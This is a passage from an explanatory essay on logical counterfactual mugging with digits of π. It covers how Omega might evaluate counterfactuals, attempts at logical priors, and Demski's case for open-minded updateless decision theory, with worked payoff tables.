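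To decide whether an agent should get the reward, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit had the opposite parity. The 10,001st digit is a 5, so an agent whose game uses that digit should get $10,000 if it would have paid had the digit been even. Nesov described two ways Omega could check this.

In one, Omega finds the step in the agent's program that computes whether the digit is odd, replaces it with the answer "even", and runs the edited program. Suppose the agent has foolishly written a program that pays only when the digit is odd. The original program would pay, since 5 is odd, but the edited one does not, so the agent gets nothing.

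The other account treats the digit's position as random, the same method that earlier gave a probability of 1/10 that a remote digit is 7. Omega runs the unchanged program on a different position, such as the 10,000th, where the digit is even, so nothing impossible happens in this test.

The position is a single input that is easy to find in the program. The digit's parity may be harder to find, because the program could compute it in several places or in deliberately obscure code. If Omega edits one calculation and misses another, the agent can notice that they disagree. Changing the position creates no such disagreement, because every method of computing the 10,000th digit gives an 8.

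Dai pointed out that Omega could also just tell the agent that the digit is even and see what it does. This test has a definite result, since it only involves running the agent's program on a particular input. However, an agent can exploit it by computing the digit and paying only if Omega's statement is false. The agent then never pays when the digit really is even, and still passes the test when it is odd. The averages below assume that each parity has a probability of 1/2 before anyone computes the digit:

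| How Omega tests the agent | Agent always pays | Agent pays only if its calculation contradicts Omega |
|---|---|---|
| States the wrong parity | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Edits every calculation of the digit | $4,950 | $0 |
| Uses another position | $4,950 | $0 |

### Would you pay because 0 is even?

Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega replaced "the 10,000th digit of π" with "the 10,000th positive integer", or with "0". If Nesov would not pay, he would have to explain why π is different, since the agent can compute that digit too. If he would, somebody would have to work out what the agent would do if 0 were odd.

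Nesov replied that the cases differ only in degree. Most of what an agent knows does not depend on the 10,000th digit of π, so Omega can change the agent's belief about it while leaving nearly everything else unchanged. So much other knowledge depends on the parity of 0 or 1 that changing that belief would be very hard, but Nesov thought the same idea should apply.

Such edits may have no single right result. In another exchange, a reader asked what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Ordinary long multiplication gives 30 + 8 = 38, but someone who multiplies in binary might never use the fact that Omega changed. Nesov replied, "Which 3*3?", meaning that one has to specify which part of a particular program to change.

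Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of π were even. The answer depends on how Omega's program handles the question. An agent that knew this program and stood to gain enough would rewrite itself to get the answer it wanted. Dai inferred that no decision theory that has to cover such problems is reflectively consistent, because an agent using it would sometimes want to switch to another.

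Dai also suggested a way to justify paying without supposing that π could be different. If Omega tests edited copies, an agent whose calculation returns "even" cannot tell whether the digit is even or the agent is a copy with an edited calculation. It should therefore act as if it did not know whether the digit is even. This argument works only if the agent thinks it might be a copy.

### From betting beforehand to paying afterwards

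*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) connects the mugging to an ordinary bet. Suppose an agent cannot yet compute the millionth digit of π but can write a program that will have time to compute it before facing Omega. Any winnings or losses will go to the agent.

1. The agent has to decide only whether the program should pay if Omega asks.
2. Omega asks only if the digit is even, so a program that pays will win $10,000 if the digit is odd and lose $100 if it is even.
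3. An agent that gives each parity a probability of 1/2 would gladly take a bet on those terms, so it should write a program that pays.
4. If a good decision theory always does what the agent would have committed itself to doing, the agent should also pay when it faces Omega itself, even after computing the digit.

The conclusion is hard to accept because the digit may be as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4 to an agent with enough computing power. The agent would have to keep caring about a world it can easily see is impossible. It would need a permanent logical prior, a set of probabilities for logical statements that no later calculation changes.

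Some readers rejected the comparison with a coin. One argued that an agent that sees how a coin landed learns which of several cases it is in, and the others keep their value, whereas an agent that computes a digit learns which cases exist at all, and the rest are worth nothing. On this view, the agent should pay when a coin is used but refuse when a digit is used. This does not explain what the agent should do while it is still writing the program, when it cannot tell which case is worth nothing.

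Another reader thought the problem made no sense if the agent checks the digit before paying. If the digit is odd, no correct check will show that it is even, so nothing determines what the agent would have done if a check had shown that. One proposed solution compares the lengths of proofs. If the agent's program always pays, anyone can quickly prove "if the digit is even, the agent pays" by reading the program. To prove "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay", one would first have to prove that the digit is odd, which takes much longer. Omega should therefore conclude that the agent would pay.

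This rule penalises an agent when the digit happens to have a short proof, and it can give strange answers for other reasons too. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that would take a certain action if its theory's axioms were inconsistent, because its search for a proof would then succeed. The proof-length rule implies that if the agent took this action, the axioms would be inconsistent and the agent would get nothing. Intuitively, though, the axioms would still be consistent and the agent would get 10.

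The agent's decision may also depend on how Omega chose the digit. If Omega knew π beforehand and looked for an even digit, it could reliably take $100 from anyone willing to pay. Nesov's version rules this out by assuming that Omega's decision to play does not depend on the answer. A reader of Dai's later work proposed that the agent should pay if Omega used a truly random process to choose either the position or whether to look for an odd or even digit.

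### Paperclips and staples

Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, described a case in which two agents could both have gained from a deal. One wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as many staples as possible. Omega uses the millionth digit of π to decide which of them controls the universe and what the universe can produce:

| Digit | Agent in control | Paperclips it could make | Staples it could make |
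|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip agent | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Even | Staple agent | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

The paperclip agent has checked the digit and found that it is odd. The staple agent now asks for control, arguing that they would both have agreed to exchange control before they knew the digit. At that point, agreeing to the exchange would have raised the paperclip agent's expected number of paperclips from ½ × 10¹⁰ to ½ × 10²⁰, and the staple agent's expected number of staples by the same amount. But if the paperclip agent hands over control now, it will get no paperclips.

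One reader first argued that the paperclip agent should keep control, because both agents can compute the digit and see that the staple agent has nothing to offer. Dai then asked what the paperclip agent should do if, before it could compute the digit, it had the chance to replace itself with an agent that would keep the deal. The reader admitted to being confused. Knowing the digit seemed to make both agents worse off on average, whatever the digit was, because it removed any reason to exchange control.

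Dai gave the practical example of two people who are building an AI system together and want different things from it. They could agree now on how much weight to give each person's goals, before they know how capable the system will be or which goals it will find easy to achieve. Or they could have the system work out a fair compromise later, when it knows more. By then it may also know which of them would lose from a deal that both would have accepted at the start. Dai did not say which they should choose, and asked how far such reasoning should go, since an agent might have made very different deals if it had not known that 1 + 1 = 2.

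### Three attempts at a logical prior

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes attempts, mostly by its author and Paul Christiano, to design an agent that pays Omega and still uses its computing power sensibly. The agent should pay in a mugging that depends on a digit of π. But if someone offers it an ordinary bet on the same digit, it should compute the digit and bet only if it will win.

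They began with the earlier method of drawing a theory at random, one sentence at a time. To keep worlds where a digit of π is wrong, they rejected a sentence only if there was a short proof that it was inconsistent with the sentences already chosen. But sometimes both a sentence and its negation have such a proof, so the process can add neither. They considered going back to adjust the earlier probabilities, but could not show that the probabilities would ever converge.

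Next, they gave each complete theory a quality between 0 and 1, defined as the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency check. The quality of a statement was the highest quality of any theory containing it. They said that A would lead to B if "A and B" had the same quality as A. This definition failed for the axioms of arithmetic, which are compatible both with the statement that they are consistent and with its negation. Both combinations have a quality of 1, so the definition implied that the axioms would lead to both the statement and its negation.

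The third attempt used random proofs, with shorter ones more likely. To estimate the result of an action, the agent considers valid proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, I get u". It gives each u a probability equal to the share of these proofs that end in that u, with each proof weighted by how likely it is to come up. Suppose there are two such proofs about taking a $10 note. One uses 50 symbols to prove that the agent gets $10. The other uses 60 to prove that the agent gets nothing, by first proving that it will not take the note. If each extra symbol halves a proof's weight, the shorter proof has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, and the agent gives $10 a probability of 99.9%. This greatly reduces the influence of the misleading proofs in the five-and-ten problem, provided they are longer than the others.

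The same method works with inconsistent theories. The agent can give half its weight to arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of π is even" and half to arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of π is odd". One of these theories is inconsistent, but most of its absurd proofs are long and have little weight.

An agent that gave the two theories equal weight and chose only between accepting and refusing would accept the ordinary bet without computing the digit. The solution, which uses another idea of Dai's, was to have the agent choose what program to run next. If computing the digit costs nothing, and the ordinary bet has the same payoffs as the mugging, the averages are:

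| Program | Ordinary bet | Mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or pay without computing the digit | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Compute the digit, then accept or pay only if it is odd | $5,000 | $0 |

The agent therefore computes the digit for the bet and ignores it in the mugging, as the group had wanted. But this result requires a suitable prior, and the group did not determine which theories it should include or how to weight them.

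### How ignorant should the prior be?

At Omega's prices, an updateless agent pays if its prior gives the winning case a probability above 100/10,100, or about 1%. Whether it pays therefore depends on which deductions its prior already reflects. Suppose the prior gives even odds to anything it has not settled:

| What the prior reflects | Pays because 0 is even? | Pays because the 10,000th digit of π is even? |
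|---|---|---|
| No arithmetic | yes | yes |
| Simple arithmetic, but not the digit | no | yes |
| The digit as well | no | no |

Most people who want to pay for the digit but not for 0 would choose the middle row. To find it, a reader discussing Dai's bargaining problem suggested that the agent should keep the logical uncertainty that it or its programmer had when making the most general commitment about the future. Someone who knew the first digit of π but not the millionth would then keep only deals about the millionth. The timing still matters a lot, because a programmer who spent another day computing digits would create an agent that refused more deals.

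An earlier prior allows more deals but may be worth very little. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out that a logical inductor's first probabilities can be almost anything, because it has not yet done any reasoning. An agent that stuck to them would be following arbitrary judgements that later reasoning could never correct.

### Open-minded updatelessness

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory, 2024) argues that an agent should eventually stop relying on its original prior. In his first example, Omega comes back every week, asks for another $100, and explains that it is still using the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. If an updateless agent values money in proportion to its amount, paying every week is a larger version of paying once, so the agent never stops. Demski expects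 many people to have doubts by the hundredth week, and stronger doubts if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

He argues more generally that an agent has to learn what kind of problem it faces, which requires a broad prior that gives some weight to many strange worlds. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 1/2 to Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. A policy of paying Omega is then worth ½ × $4,950 = $2,475. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent will refuse Omega even after years on Earth without seeing a lizard, because it cannot stop giving weight to Lizard World. An ordinary agent would have stopped by then.

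Demski considers a rule he calls Eventual Learning, though he does not fully endorse it. At time t, the agent chooses the policy that looks best according to its beliefs at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. For example, the agent might always use the beliefs it had at half its present age. If it learns a digit on day 100, then on day 150 it will still pay in a mugging that uses that digit, because it is using its beliefs from day 75. From day 200 onwards it will refuse, but it can still pay in new muggings that use digits it has only just learned.

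The obvious objection is that the agent's earlier self would stop it from changing its mind if it could. Demski replies that this assumes the earlier self has a prior worth trusting. When philosophers describe a mugging with a fair coin, they give the agent a prior that fits the situation, but a real agent may start with a bad one. He imagines that people have narrowed down the correct prior for an AI system to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster, and that the system could work out which is right. They would want it to do so rather than keep giving each candidate equal weight.

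Demski also suggests treating the two outcomes of the coin as parties to a bargain. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. If the bargain maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two cases, the agent should pay exactly twice:

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
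| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Demski admits this is only a toy example. The agent in the tails case gets nothing in return for the money, so it would have no reason to agree unless the bargain also covered other matters.

The term "open-minded" comes from *Open-minded updatelessness*, an earlier proposal published by the Center on Long-Term Risk about agents that become aware of a possibility they had never considered. Such an agent revises its prior to include the new possibility, then asks what commitment it should have made. The proposal, according to a reply by its authors, gives up no expected value in the relevant sense, because the agent does what would have been best by the prior it should have had. The proposal leaves logical uncertainty aside. An agent that computes a digit of π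 has usually considered both parities already, so the proposal does not determine whether that agent should pay.

### Which beliefs can an agent safely update?

In the discussion of Demski's essay, one reader proposed that agents should keep their prior about physics but update on logical facts. Such an agent would pay Omega when the offer depended on a coin toss, but not when it depended on a digit the agent had computed. Another reader objected that no update is safe in general, because some predictor could always punish an agent for making it. Demski replied that an agent could accept Omega's offer a limited number of times, to get some of the benefit without giving up too much in any one case.

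Another reader doubted that an updateless agent has any trouble learning. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation determines which is which. An updateless agent can adopt the policy of finishing the computation and then opening the envelope with the $100, without changing its prior.

Demski's answer concerns an agent that is unsure what it should value. It gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that puppies are valuable and that rainbows are, and it will later see evidence showing which is true. Rainbows are easier to make, so filling the universe with them is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, while filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Following the evidence is worth ½ × 90 + ½ × 100 = 95 on average, and always making rainbows is worth only 50, so in this case the updateless agent learns from the evidence.

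Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the agent makes in the other case matters just as much. Always making rainbows is then worth ½ × (100 + 100) = 100, while following the evidence is still worth 95, so the agent will make rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors" and thinks they are hard to exclude from a broad prior. The reader was not sure that they made sense.

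There was also disagreement about whether updateless agents would want to remain updateless. Demski and colleagues proved in 2025 that such agents would have no reason to change if each agent chooses its whole policy at once and its results depend only on what it does. Under those conditions, any plan in which the agent modifies itself produces the same behaviour as some plan without self-modification, so it can't be better. A critic of the 2024 essay had doubted that results depend only on behaviour. Someone programming an AI system today may be making a choice that resembles the choices of other people, while the choice the system makes a thousand years later may resemble those of other advanced systems. The two choices could therefore be evidence of different things about the world.

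Demski and colleagues also describe a mugging in which some information is useful and some is not. Omega's coin is biased, and every bias is equally likely. Omega asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and gives it $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss that counts, Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses.

If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing these particular practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the coin's bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the first ten practice tosses all land heads, the probability of another head is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. If Omega instead considers everything the agent might have seen, and gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and always pay. So an updateless agent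 should use a piece of information if Omega takes it as given, and otherwise ignore it.

Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations in the same way. It would use what it had worked out unless it had a good reason not to, so a poor prior would do less harm. They could not yet say how to do this. An agent observing coins has a fixed list of things it might see, but when it calculates, each moment of thought changes its beliefs, so they treat all its beliefs together as the observation. A logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements at any time, and a statement describing all those probabilities is too long to be among those statements. Sam Eisenstat has found a way to extend the inductor's probabilities to such descriptions. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would let an updateless agent use the extended probabilities,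 but they have not proved it.
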